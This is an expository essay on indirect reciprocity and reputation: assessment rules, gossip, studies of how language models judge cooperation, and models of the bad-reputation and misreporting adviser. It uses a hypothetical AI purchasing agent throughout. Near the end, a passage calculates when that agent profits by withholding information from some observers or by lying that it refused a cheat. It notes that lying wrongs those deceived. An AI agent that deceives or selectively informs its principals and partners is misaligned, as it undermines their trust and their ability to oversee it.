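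Under simple standing, by contrast, a share 1 − e of observers approve of a donor that helps, whatever they think of the recipient. Each act of help therefore removes earlier disagreements about the donor. When e is small, agents help in about 1 − 2e of their meetings, or 98% if observers make mistakes in 1% of cases. Half of the refusals come from observers misjudging an act of help. The other half arise because a donor that wrongly thinks a recipient is bad refuses to help it, and most observers then think badly of the donor.

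At an error rate of 10%, simple standing is stable when help is worth three times its cost, but not when it is worth at most 1.1 times or at least 20 times its cost. When help is very valuable, agents that think well of everybody can spread. The stable range is wider when errors are rarer. Only two other rules can be stable, and neither is useful for cooperation. They are shunning, under which agents rarely help, and regarding everyone as bad.

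The two studies test different things about simple standing, so their results only appear to conflict. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki start with a population that already uses the rule and find that a few newcomers can't disrupt it. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, small populations can drift into universal refusal and then almost never leave it, because refusers look good to the few agents that try simple standing. So a community that already uses simple standing may well keep it, but that doesn't mean a community of refusers will adopt it.

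Researchers also disagree somewhat over which entry in the table matters most. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* emphasizes the entry for a good donor who helps a bad recipient. When opinions are private, this donor has to stay good, because otherwise cooperative agents lose their reputations whenever they help someone they consider good but an observer considers bad. Only half of the leading eight rules judge this donor to be good, and consistent standing, the most successful rule in Hilbe and colleagues' main comparison, isn't one of them. Consistent standing had only two competitors there, so its success is weak evidence that the entry doesn't matter.

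Whether suppliers share their opinions matters most to the purchasing agent when it deals with a firm that has a bad reputation. If all the suppliers know the firm cheated, the agent can refuse to help it and keep the approval of any supplier that uses one of the leading eight. If only some know, the rest will think the agent refused a good firm. Helping the cheat instead would be safe with suppliers that use image scoring or simple standing, but those that use stern judging and know about the cheating would object.

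### Getting observers to agree

Gossip is one of several ways researchers have proposed to prevent or repair disagreement. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) model it in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*. In the version Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) use in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, a randomly chosen agent adopts another agent's opinions at each step. Disagreement falls to about 37% of its original level once agents have done this an average of one time each, and to about 5% after an average of three times each.

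Copying makes opinions agree without making them accurate. If Alder and Birch had both adopted Cedar's view of Birch, all three firms would have shared a false opinion, and Birch would have had to rebuild a reputation it had not deserved to lose.

A public institution can do the same job faster. If a trading platform publishes one rating for each buyer and every supplier relies on it, assessment is public again and stern judging works. But a mistaken rating hurts the buyer's standing with every supplier at once, and a supplier that distrusts the platform will go back to its own judgment.

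Observers can also judge an act from the donor's point of view, which the literature calls empathy. An empathetic Alder would ask what Cedar believed about Birch when it refused. Cedar believed that Birch was bad, so its refusal was justified from its own point of view, and Alder would continue to think well of Cedar. The disagreement would stop at the second step. But Alder needs to know what Cedar believed, and a firm that never helps anybody could always say it thought the recipient was bad.

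Michel-Mata and colleagues point out that all three remedies can fail when empathy, communication or trust in institutions breaks down. They propose that each observer look at several of a donor's acts before judging, and forgive some bad ones. In the simplest version, which they call "look twice, forgive once", an observer samples two acts and calls the donor good if at least one was good.

Suppose that, because of mistakes, only 95% of an honest donor's acts look good to an observer, and 2% of a defector's do. If the observer looks at two acts instead of one and forgives one bad act, it approves of the honest donor 99.75% of the time and of the defector about 4% of the time. Mistakes then rarely hurt the honest donor and help the defector very little. If the observer requires both acts to look good, it approves of the honest donor only about 90% of the time.

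Forgiveness can make even stern judging work. Let r be the chance that one agent thinks well of another, and suppose everyone is a discriminator and makes no further mistakes. An act looks good to an observer when the donor and observer agree about the recipient, which happens with probability r² + (1 − r)². If observers judge on a single act, this probability is the next value of r. Starting from 0.9, r falls to 0.82, then 0.70, then 0.58, and eventually settles at one-half. If observers instead watch two acts and forgive one that looks bad, r rises from 0.9 to 0.97 and then to more than 0.99, and it rises toward 1 even when it starts at one-half.

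Michel-Mata and colleagues ran the full model with help worth five times what the helper gave up, and with 2% error rates in both acting and judging. Agents that always refused to help took over when observers looked at single acts under stern judging, and also when observers looked twice and forgave nothing. When observers looked twice and forgave one bad act, discriminators could persist against both unconditional helpers and unconditional refusers, and more than 99.8% of meetings ended in help under both image scoring and stern judging. In populations that mixed these two rules, the share stayed above 97.5% wherever discriminators prevailed.

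More information wasn't always better. When agents could choose how many acts to look at, without a penalty for looking at more, they generally evolved to use the smallest number available above one. Well-informed observers tend to be lenient toward less informed ones, which can then refuse occasionally without losing their good reputation.

This cure doesn't start cooperation among agents that always refuse to help. A lone agent that looks at two acts and forgives one bad one can't spread among them, because it will judge some of them good and give them help they never return. The cure also requires at least two acts to look at, which a new purchasing agent won't have.

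### When one of the agents is artificial

An AI agent that deals with many people could itself make their opinions more alike. In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) added an artificial agent to a simulated population of 100 adaptive agents, which represented humans and held private opinions. The artificial agent formed its own opinions and followed a fixed policy of helping only those it thought good. The adaptive agents met it in a fraction τ of their interactions. They could change their own policies but could not copy the artificial agent's.

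Without the artificial agent, cooperation was modest under image scoring and close to zero under every other rule. A small τ was enough to raise it considerably under image scoring and simple standing. Stern judging and shunning needed a larger τ, but once τ passed a certain point, almost everybody cooperated. This happens because the agent deals directly with so many others that it can distinguish helpers from refusers more easily than they can. It rewards the helpers, so helping is advantageous again. An artificial agent that helped everybody reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing.

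More cooperation didn't always mean more agreement. Disagreement fell under simple standing and stern judging, but rose under shunning, where agents had previously agreed that nearly everyone was bad. When the artificial agent was present often enough, many of the other agents stopped discriminating and helped everybody, in effect leaving the artificial agent to punish refusers.

These results come from a model with no human participants. They also assume that all copies of the artificial agent share the same opinions, so if one copy misjudges somebody's reputation, they all do. A purchasing agent used by one manufacturer probably handles too few of a supplier's dealings to have much effect, but an agent that buys for half an industry might handle enough.

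Pires and Santos also build on earlier research which found that people judge other people mainly by their intentions, but artificial agents mainly by their actions. In the main version of their model, people therefore apply image scoring to the artificial agent, whatever rule they use for each other. If suppliers do this too, the purchasing agent may lose its good reputation by refusing a known cheat, even in a community that would excuse a human buyer for doing the same.

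### The rules language models apply

Observers may also be language models, or people who ask one for advice. Pires and colleagues asked 21 language models to judge donors in 43,200 short scenarios. Each prompt described the donor and the recipient, and specified whether the model had previously thought the recipient good or bad and whether the donor helped. The model had to answer "good" or "bad". The prompts varied in wording, in the gender and region the names suggested, and in what the recipient needed, such as money or food.

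Every model except the small Llama 2 7B generally judged helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. Most also judged helping a bad recipient as good, but they varied in how they judged refusing one, which puts them somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models in a family tended to be closer to simple standing, so they judged these refusals less harshly. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule for bad recipients.

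You can't reliably predict a model's rule from the company that made it. Claude 3.5 Haiku very consistently applied a rule close to image scoring, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same company, judged quite differently. Nearly all the models' verdicts also changed somewhat with the names in the prompt, and the situation described made a larger difference.

Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 agents who all judged one another by the same assessment rule. Help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, and agents erred in 1% of actions and 1% of judgments. With public reputations, agents helped in 96% of meetings under stern judging, about 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the language models' rules fell between image scoring and simple standing, so they would sustain cooperation in roughly half to three-quarters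 of meetings.

GPT-4o's rule closely resembled simple standing, but it sometimes approved of donors that refused good recipients, and this small difference was enough to keep cooperation low. Of the rules compared, Llama 3.3 70B's did best when reputations were public but produced almost no cooperation when they were private, as one would expect from stern judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule did only moderately well with public reputations, and only slightly worse with private ones.

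The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and accepts its verdict, which is an extreme case. Suppliers using different models would disagree even if they all saw the same acts correctly.

Pires and colleagues also tried to change the models' rules with extra instructions. Telling the models that their verdicts could influence others, and that their goal was to maximize cooperation, moved all the tested models toward image scoring. Asking them whether a verdict rewarded cooperation and discouraged refusal made them harsher on refusers. Asking them to put themselves in the donor's place had no consistent effect, moving Phi-4 toward simple standing and Llama 3.1 8B toward shunning.

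Image scoring was a good choice for the instruction to maximize cooperation only when reputations were private, since it produced much less cooperation than stern judging when they were public.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so their verdicts are less useful than the method. A designer who knows which model a supplier uses to vet buyers can give that model a few dozen cases from the agent's trade and see how it judges an agent for refusing a cheat. Varying the names and the details of the request would show how much to trust its judgments.

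### Judging acts in groups

So far each act has had one recipient, but when the purchasing agent shares freight with other buyers, it can't help one of them without helping the rest. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such cases, with public reputations. In its main example, three players can each put 1 into a common pot, which is multiplied by R and shared equally. With R = 2, each player gains 1 if all contribute, but gets back only two-thirds of its own contribution, so each would do better by not contributing.

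The observer now has to consider whether the player was good or bad, how many of the other two were good, and whether the player contributed. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 entries instead of eight. Wei and colleagues found 128 rules that remained stable and kept payoffs above 90% of the maximum, even when R was as low as 1.1. These rules share five entries, and the other seven can each take either value, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules.

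Four of the five verdicts are that contributing alongside two good players is good and holding back is bad, whatever the player's own reputation (Wei and colleagues call this "all good, help"). The fifth is that a good player stays good if it holds back when exactly one of the others is bad ("one bad, halt"). To stop free riders, players have to hold back even when only one partner is bad, because free riders are rare when they first appear and so nearly always turn up alone in a group of good players. Groups with two bad players are so uncommon in a healthy population that the verdicts on them hardly matter.

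With two players, the share of agents with good reputations settles at the same level wherever it starts. But in groups of three, 12 of the 128 rules have a tipping point. If too few agents start with good reputations, bad agents almost never join a group where contributing would restore theirs, and the whole population ends up bad. Rules that let agents recover their reputations even when good partners are scarce prevent this, as does keeping false accusations from becoming much more common than undeserved praise.

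Wei and colleagues gave the three-player cases to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeling the two acts X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" wouldn't influence the answers. Given only the basic facts, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back almost regardless of reputations, which is close to image scoring. When the prompt explained what the leading eight have in common, or said that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders, the models approved of holding back more often, mostly when both other players had bad reputations.

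They approved in only a minority of cases when the group had exactly one bad player. If suppliers rely on a model like these, a purchasing agent should expect to lose its good reputation when it stops paying into a freight pool because one of its two partners never pays. This holds even if the model has information about the free rider.

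## Choose when observers want different things

After working out how the agent's observers judge, a designer may find that no single act will please them all. Suppose a supplier that has cheated other buyers asks the purchasing agent for early payment, and all the agent's future partners know about the cheating. A share x of them use image scoring, so they approve if the agent helps. The rest use stern judging, so they approve only if it refuses.

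Let V be what a good name with all these partners would be worth to the agent, and assume that a good name with half of them is worth half as much. Helping costs c and wins the approval of the image scorers. Refusing costs nothing and wins the approval of the stern judges. So helping is worth xV − c, refusing is worth (1 − x)V, and helping is better if

x > 1/2 + c/(2V)

With c = 1 and V = 4, helping is the better choice only if x, the share of partners who are image scorers, is above 0.625. If 70% are image scorers, helping is worth 1.8 and refusing 1.2. If 60% are, helping is worth 1.4 and refusing 1.6, so the agent should refuse and side with the minority, because it can win their approval without giving up c.

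Either way, the agent loses some of its partners. At x = 0.625, it gets 1.5 whatever it does, whereas a good reputation with everyone would have given it 4.

The share x should measure how much the partners are worth, not how many there are. Suppose eight small suppliers, worth 0.25 each, use image scoring, and two large ones, worth 1 each, use stern judging. Four-fifths of the suppliers want the agent to help, but they account for only half of V, so refusing is better by 2 to 1. But if the large suppliers would hear of the act only a quarter of the time, their approval adds just 0.5 in expectation, so the agent should help.

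V depends on how long a bad name lasts. Under both rules, an agent regains its good name the next time it helps a good recipient. If it does that every week, V may be just the one or two favors it would miss in the meantime. If V is less than c, the agent should refuse, whatever the value of x.

A designer who isn't sure of x can use its average, since both payoffs are linear in x, but finding out more may be worthwhile. If x is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, the average is 0.65, and always helping earns 1.6. A designer who knew the true value would refuse at 0.4, earning 2.4, and help at 0.9, earning 2.6, for an average of 2.5. It would therefore be worth giving up as much as 0.9 of the payoff to learn how the suppliers judge.

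### Two audiences, one actor

Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014) point out in *What is a good reputation?* that when audiences have different preferences, it isn't obvious what a "good" reputation means. More reputation may not be better either, because the return to reputation can fall as well as rise.

In a well-known example from American schools, peers tell some Black students who get good grades that they are "acting white". *An Economic Analysis of "Acting White"* (Austen-Smith and Fryer, 2005) models this as signaling to two audiences. It starts from Michael Spence's theory of education, which is summarized in Kellogg Insight's *Acting White or Just Acting Rationally*. Education is easier for good workers than for bad ones, so employers can take it as a sign of quality and reward it with higher pay. When employers are the only audience, people at each ability level choose a different amount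 of education, so employers can tell them apart.

Austen-Smith and Fryer then add a peer group that may reject people for the same signals that raise their wages. The most able still get the education that reveals their ability, and the group rejects them. In some cases the least able also reveal their ability, and the group accepts them. People in between all get the same level of education, so the group accepts them but employers can't tell them apart.

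The peers in this model needn't dislike education as such. *An Empirical Analysis of 'Acting White'* (Fryer and Torelli, 2005) tested several explanations against data on students' grades and popularity. A two-audience model, in which education indicates how much a person would give up by staying loyal to the group, fit the data best. The "acting white" effect was stronger among high achievers and in schools with more contact between races, and absent in predominantly Black schools and in private schools. Theories of self-sabotage or of a culture opposed to achievement didn't fit the data.

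The rival manufacturer's agent might reason like these peers. It may have nothing against early payment, but it might conclude that an agent on very good terms with suppliers needs other buyers less, and may be the first to leave a freight-sharing arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. If so, the purchasing agent could keep paying early and reassure the rival by committing to the freight arrangement for longer.

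### Whether the audiences see the same acts

In Austen-Smith and Fryer's model, employers and peers both see how much education a person has. Bar-Isaac and Deb's *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (2013) examines what changes when each audience sees only part of what the agent does.

In one of their examples, a middle manager reports to a finance director and a marketing director, and completes two projects each period. A project can be pure finance, pure marketing or a mixture. Each director values a project of their own kind at 1, a mixture at m, and a project of the other kind at 0, and rewards the manager for the two projects that director expects. The manager is naturally suited to either finance or marketing, but the directors don't know which. A project of the manager's natural kind costs the manager nothing, a mixture costs k, and a project of the opposite kind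 costs K.

A manager who does only the projects that come naturally earns 2 from one director and nothing from the other. A manager who does two mixed projects earns 2m from each director, or 4m − 2k in total after costs. A manager who does one finance project and one marketing project earns 1 from each, or 2 − K in total after costs. Which of these choices can last depends on what the directors see. The payoffs in the table use m = 0.8, k = 0.2 and K = 0.5, and γ is the discount factor.

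| What the manager does | Payoff per period | If both directors see both projects | If each director sees one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural kind only | 2 | Always possible | Possible if K ≥ 2γ/(1 − γ) |
| Two mixtures | 2.8 | Possible if k ≤ γ(2m − 1) | Impossible |
| One project of each kind | 1.5 | Impossible | Possible if K ≤ γ |

When both directors see everything, the manager can compromise by choosing mixtures. A patient manager keeps doing so because any departure would reveal the manager's natural kind and permanently lose one director's support. This requires m to be above one-half, meaning that each director prefers a mixture to an even chance of getting its favorite or least favorite project.

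Compromise stops working when each director sees only one project. A manager suited to finance would give the finance director a pure finance project. That is easier for the manager than a mixed project, the finance director would like it more, and the marketing director would never find out.

It is then hard for the manager even to be straightforward. If the directors believed that managers only ever did projects of their natural kind, a finance manager could pay K once to do a marketing project for the marketing director. Each director would then think the manager was naturally suited to their own kind of project, and would pay 2 in every later period. At γ = 0.9 the extra income would be worth 18, so the manager would be tempted if K were less than 18. The directors know this, so each pays only for the one project they can see. The manager has to keep pleasing both of them just to earn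 1.5, which is less than the 2 from doing projects of the manager's natural kind.

Bar-Isaac and Deb consider only equilibria in which the manager doesn't randomize and responds just to the directors' current beliefs. They find that the manager can't sustain a compromise if the relationship lasts only two periods, even when both directors see everything. A purchasing agent's compromises may therefore be less credible when it is about to be replaced.

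The result also depends on each director caring about both projects. If each director rewards the manager only for what that director receives, the manager can sometimes please both openly. Similarly, a supplier that cares only about when its own invoices get paid won't mind if the purchasing agent has a different arrangement with someone else. The agent has trouble with observers who care about its dealings with others but can see only some of them, such as a client who reads the payment log but never hears what the agent promised its suppliers.

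### The honest mechanic who loses every customer

Concern for reputation can do harm even when an agent and its observers want exactly the same thing. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, model a car mechanic whose wish to look good destroys all the value of their dealings. Wolitzky (2024) gives a short proof in *Reputation in Markets*, which the numbers below follow.

Each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The customer's payoff is 1 from the right repair and −2 from the wrong one. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as his customers, while a bad mechanic replaces every engine. Each customer decides once whether to come, and staying home gives a payoff of 0. Before deciding, the customer sees which repairs the mechanic did for earlier customers but not which ones they needed.

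If customers knew nothing about earlier repairs, a good mechanic would have no reason to do the wrong repair. With a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad, a customer could expect a payoff of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.985.

If customers can see the record, every replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, because an honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces them all. The odds start at 1 to 99. After seven replacements in a row they are 128 to 99, a probability of 56%, and after eight, 256 to 99, or 72%. Customers stay away once the probability is above two-thirds, so eight replacements in a row would end the business. A single tune-up proves that the mechanic is good, because a bad one never does any.

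Suppose the mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and the eighth car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he gets 1 now and nothing afterwards. If he does a tune-up instead, he gets −2 now, but he proves he is good and gets 1 from every later customer. At a discount factor of 0.9, the tune-up is worth −2 + 9 = 7. A mechanic with a discount factor above 0.75 will do the needless tune-up, although he dislikes it as much as the customer does.

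The eighth customer can work out that, whatever the car needs, a good mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine. Either repair is right only half the time, so a visit is worth −0.5 on average and the customer stays at home.

But then seven replacements are already enough to end the business. The mechanic therefore faces the same choice with the seventh car, after six replacements, so the seventh customer stays at home too. The same reasoning applies to the sixth customer, and so on back to the first, so nobody hires the mechanic, even though he is 99% likely to be good.

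This proof assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has shown he is good. Without that assumption, they may hire him occasionally, but Ely and Välimäki show that his average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

This result is odd because the danger that starts it is so unlikely. An honest mechanic has only a 1 in 256 chance of meeting eight worn-out engines in a row. The full collapse also needs customers who can reason through eight steps and expect the mechanic to do the same, and real motorists probably don't. The last step is much easier to believe, because a mechanic who is one bad-looking repair away from losing his customers has a strong reason to do the repair that looks better.

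Customers' responses to an expert's verdicts do create this pressure. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Demand also responded to a firm's failure rate across all its customers. An honest inspector who happens to see a lot of dirty cars is in much the same position as the mechanic with a run of worn-out engines. The inspector's other audience, the state, presumably wants dirty cars to fail.

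### The adviser who misreports

An adviser can harm people by giving the wrong advice, much as the mechanic harms his customers by doing the wrong repair. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) imagines a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she tells this to a policy maker, he will think it more likely that she is racist and will pay less attention to her advice on other subjects. So she may recommend affirmative action against her own judgment, and if the policy maker expects this, he won't believe her when she recommends it sincerely.

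Morris's model also fits a financial adviser. An investor is deciding how much to put into an asset, which is equally likely to do well or badly. The adviser has private information that is right three times in four. She probably wants what is best for the investor, but she may be trying to sell her own stock and want him to buy either way. The investor hears her advice, decides, and then sees how the asset did. Later he asks her about another one.

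Suppose the investor thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is unbiased, and expects an unbiased adviser to report truthfully and a biased one always to say "buy". Bayes' rule gives his opinion of her afterwards:

| Advice | The asset does well | The asset does badly |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | 75% | 50% |
| "Don't buy" | 100% | 100% |

Saying "buy" lowers the adviser's reputation even when she turns out to be right, and saying "don't buy" raises it even when she turns out to be wrong. An unbiased adviser with good news about the asset must therefore choose between helping the investor now and keeping his trust for next time. In Morris's model, she cares only about the investor's decisions and wants a good reputation so that he will listen to her later.

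Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the first piece of advice conveys no information. Once unbiased advisers start saying "don't buy" against their own evidence, the investor learns less from those words and reacts to them less. Misreporting then does less damage to his decision, which makes it even more attractive. Raising the value of a good reputation enough therefore makes unbiased advisers' advice useless instead of helping them stand out.

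Reputation can also help the investor. A biased adviser who wants to look unbiased may sometimes give honest advice, and the investor may learn which kind of adviser he has. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm. When the present decision matters more to the investor than the later one, an unbiased adviser can report truthfully, and the investor gets only the benefits.

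The direction of the distortion depends on what observers suspect. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, describe cases where unbiased experts take the politically incorrect position to protect their reputations. Deb, Mitchell and Pai suggest that politicians may enact risky policies that will probably fail, to look as if they have ideas.

A purchasing agent that also advises its client could easily end up like Morris's adviser. If the client suspects the agent of being soft on suppliers, the agent has a reason to advise against every price increase, even those that would keep a good supplier in business. The client would then have good reason to discount that advice.

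### When the harm disappears

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identified three conditions that the mechanic's problem shares with others like it. Customers must be free to stay away. Everything the agent could do to attract them must have some chance of looking like what a bad agent would do. And the agent must have another option that is less likely to look bad but isn't what customers want.

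The same problem can arise without expert knowledge. Their other example is a teacher whose students see past evaluations before deciding whether to enroll. Good teaching earns a good evaluation 90% of the time and poor teaching 10% of the time, but the teacher can also manipulate the evaluations to guarantee good ones. A teacher who can't risk another bad evaluation will manipulate them, and then has no reason to teach well. Students who foresee this don't enroll. A purchasing agent that could influence its own rating on a trading platform would have the same incentive.

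The harm disappears if enough mechanics are honest by nature and never think about their reputation. With the payoffs above, if the chance of meeting such a mechanic is more than one-third, customers will come whatever the other mechanics do, since even in the worst case they break even at one-third (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = 0). A smaller chance can be enough, but if naturally honest and bad mechanics are both very rare, the naturally honest ones must be many times more common than the bad ones.

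A visible gift can also solve the problem. If the mechanic gives a customer more than 0.5 in money, hiring him is worthwhile even if he does tune-ups on every car. A gift too small to make up for the bad repairs doesn't help. Ely and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which a good mechanic gives his first customer a large enough gift and a bad mechanic never does, so later customers can tell from the gift that the mechanic is good, and they keep coming.

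The problem would go away if later customers could see exactly how the mechanic decides, including what each car needed. But if they learn only whether each car worked afterwards, and there is a small chance that his diagnosis was mistaken, Ely and colleagues prove that a very patient mechanic still gets almost nothing, because every new engine continues to count against him. So a purchasing agent may need to show observers the reasons for its deals as well as how they turned out.

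A penalty worse than losing customers can also keep the mechanic honest, if needless tune-ups make that penalty more likely. A licensing board that sometimes catches needless tune-ups might impose such a penalty. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. This is encouraging for a purchasing agent, which usually deals with its suppliers and client many times.

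Morris's adviser can safely tell the truth if she can prove afterwards what she knew, and she is more likely to tell it if she values honesty for its own sake. When there are only two possible recommendations, it also helps if the investor thinks she could be biased in either direction, because then neither recommendation looks suspicious.

The purchasing agent's dealings with cheats partly resemble the mechanic's problem. Suppliers who repeatedly see the agent refuse early payment, without knowing why, may conclude that it treats all suppliers harshly. The agent might pay a known cheat early to avoid giving that impression. Doing so wouldn't hurt the other suppliers, so they would have no reason to stop dealing with the agent. But it would use the client's money to protect the agent's reputation, so the client might withdraw.

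### What the actor can do

The simplest option is to weigh the audiences and choose the act with the higher total, as in the example with image scorers and stern judges. This works well for a rare decision with known stakes, but less well as a habit, because the answer changes with the mix of observers. An agent that helps one cheat and refuses the next will look arbitrary to anyone who compares the two.

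Explaining a refusal takes little effort, but it won't change the minds of image scorers, whose rule ignores reasons. A stern judge who hadn't heard about the cheating would change its mind if it believed the explanation, so the purchasing agent should attach the other buyers' complaints as evidence. Morris's adviser likewise does better when she can prove what she knew.

However, an agent may be tempted to keep quiet. Let V be 4 and c be 1 again, with 60% image scorers and 40% stern judges, and suppose half of the stern judges don't know about the cheating. If the agent refuses to help and says nothing, only the informed stern judges approve, and it earns 0.8. If it refuses and explains why, all the stern judges approve, and it earns 1.6. But if it helps and says nothing, the image scorers and the uninformed stern judges approve, and it earns 3.2 − 1 = 2.2. So the agent would do best by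 helping the cheat and not telling the uninformed stern judges about the cheating.

The agent could also pay the cheat early and tell the stern judges that it had refused. If everybody believed it, it would have a good name with all its partners, worth 4 − 1 = 3. Suppose that it would lose everyone's approval if exposed. Lying then earns less than an honest, explained refusal if the chance of exposure is above 35%, and more if the chance is lower, at least on this narrow calculation. Lying also wrongs the suppliers who believe it, and if the lie came out, the agent's other explanations would become worthless. Bar-Isaac and Deb's manager example shows that the agent can lose out even without being exposed. Once observers know that an agent could present itself differently to each of them, they stop giving it full credit for what they see, and honest agents lose credit too.

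That is the main argument for keeping one consistent rule and letting every audience see it. The agent can no longer tailor its conduct to each audience, but observers can predict what it will do in dealings they never see, and it can compromise credibly. Whether a compromise is worth offering depends on the observers. If the agent pays the cheat after thirty days, instead of at once or after sixty, it might satisfy both groups. It might also lose both, if the image scorers see the delay as a refusal and the stern judges see the payment as help.

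The remaining option is to give up one audience. Bar-Isaac and Deb find that an agent may do better this way when two audiences see different things, provided everyone can see that it has given one up. With the numbers in the table, a manager who works only for the director whose projects come naturally to him earns 2 per period, compared with 1.5 for trying to please both. A manager who doesn't yet know where his talents lie can still gain by committing to one director if he is at least two-thirds sure that it's the right one.

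But an audience may be hard to win back. Levine (2021) explains in *The Reputation Trap* that few people want to deal with a partner who has a bad reputation, so a single event can affect an agent for a very long time. An agent with a bad reputation may rationally decide not to improve its conduct because too few people would find out, even though it would work hard to keep a good reputation if it had one. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the purchasing agent could restore its reputation by helping the next good supplier. If the suppliers it has offended stop dealing with it and stop paying attention, it should count the loss in years of missed favors, and V may be far more than 4.

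## Decide whether to punish a wrong done to someone else

The purchasing agent also observes how others behave and sometimes has to decide whether to respond. Suppose the rival manufacturer accepts parts from the small supplier and then refuses to pay the invoice of 6. The purchasing agent has lost nothing, but it shares freight with the rival and could pull out of next week's shipment. That would cost the agent 1 and the rival 3.

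Such third-party punishment raises the agent's own payoff if

s + t > c + h

where s is the agent's share of the future harm it prevents, t is what it gains from observers who trust it more, c is the cost of punishing and h is the expected loss from retaliation. Suppose the penalty makes the rival less likely to cheat again, which saves ten local firms 5 in total, or 0.5 each. There is a one in ten chance that the rival hits back and costs the agent 3, so h is 0.3. With c = 1, punishing benefits the agent only if t is more than 0.8, so the decision depends mostly on what observers make of it.

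### What people do when nobody will reward them

In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) tested whether people punish when s and t are both zero. Swiss students played anonymously and only once, so punishers had nothing to gain. In the first experiment, player A had 100 points and could give up to half of them to player B, who had none. Player C had 50 points, and each point C spent on punishment took 3 from A.

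About 60% of the 22 students in C's role punished any gift smaller than 50. When A gave nothing, C spent 14 points on average and A lost 42. That still left A with 58 points, compared with 50 after an even split, so the punishment wasn't heavy enough to make selfishness unprofitable. The students in A's role gave 24.5 points on average, not much more than the 20 or so that people typically give when nobody can punish them.

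In a second experiment, A and B could each keep 10 points or hand them to the other, and the experimenters tripled any points handed over. A player whose partner handed over their points gained 10 by keeping their own. Of the 24 students in C's role, 46% punished a player who did this, and the average penalty was about 10 points, enough to cancel the gain. When both players kept their points, only 21% punished, and each player lost less than 2 points on average. Hardly anyone punished players who had handed their points over. This roughly matches simple standing, since the third parties treated a refusal as less serious when the other player had also refused.

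Fehr and Fischbacher also compared outsiders with victims. For every 10 points that A's gift fell short of an even split, victims took about 14 points from A and outsiders took about 6. Selfishness was therefore unprofitable when the victim could punish it, but profitable when only an outsider could. Outsiders thus have a reason to step in where victims can't, as when a small supplier depends on a large customer, but a single outsider may not have much effect.

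### Punishing to look trustworthy

Punishers can make up for what they lose by punishing if observers trust them more afterwards. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) explain why observers might do so in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*. A costly signal, like education in Spence's theory, works because agents with the quality that observers are looking for usually lose less by sending it. Jordan and colleagues argue that trustworthy agents usually lose less, on balance, by punishing. An agent that relies on long relationships benefits when the victim returns the favor, and having many partners protects it from retaliation. An agent that cheats whenever it can is less likely to have either advantage.

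Suppose a new supplier is deciding whether to sell to the purchasing agent on credit. The supplier gains 1 if the agent is trustworthy and loses 2 if not, and half of all agents are trustworthy. Selling to an agent it knows nothing about is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the supplier declines. Now suppose that punishing is worthwhile for 40% of trustworthy agents and 10% of untrustworthy ones. Then 80% of punishers are trustworthy, and the supplier does best to sell only to punishers.

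Jordan and colleagues' model also covers agents that can help the victim. Suppose helping is easy enough to be worthwhile for 80% of trustworthy agents and 10% of untrustworthy ones, and that within each group, the difficulty of helping is unrelated to the difficulty of punishing.

| What the agent could do | What it did | Chance that it is trustworthy | Value of selling to it |
|---|---|---|---|
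| Punish only | Punished | 80% | 0.40 |
| Punish only | Did nothing | 40% | −0.80 |
| Punish or help | Helped but didn't punish | 84% | 0.53 |
| Punish or help | Punished but didn't help | 47% | −0.59 |

When an agent could have helped but only punished, its failure to help counts against it more than the punishment counts in its favor. The supplier can ignore punishment and look only at who helped, so agents have no reason to punish for the sake of their reputation.

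The experiments fit this well. Online participants saw somebody refuse to share money with another person, and could pay to punish the selfish player. A new partner, who knew whether they had punished, then chose how much money to send them. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the participants decided how much to return. When their only choices were to punish or do nothing, 41% punished. Partners sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers. This trust was justified, since punishers returned 8 percentage points more of what they received.

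Other participants could also share money themselves. Only 30% punished, partners sent punishers just 4 points more, and punishers returned no more than anyone else. Sharing remained a strong signal, as partners sent 37 points more to participants who had shared, and those participants returned 22 points more.

Partners seem to have given punishers more out of trust than out of fear that they would retaliate if treated badly. Jordan and colleagues tested this with a different second stage, in which participants could reject a low offer at their own expense, so partners had good reason to offer more to anyone who seemed vengeful. Punishers received only 3 points more in that version.

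The purchasing agent can usually help the small supplier, for instance by paying early for its own orders, at a cost of 1. Anyone who knows that will be less impressed that the agent pulled out of a shipment instead.

### Leaving it to others

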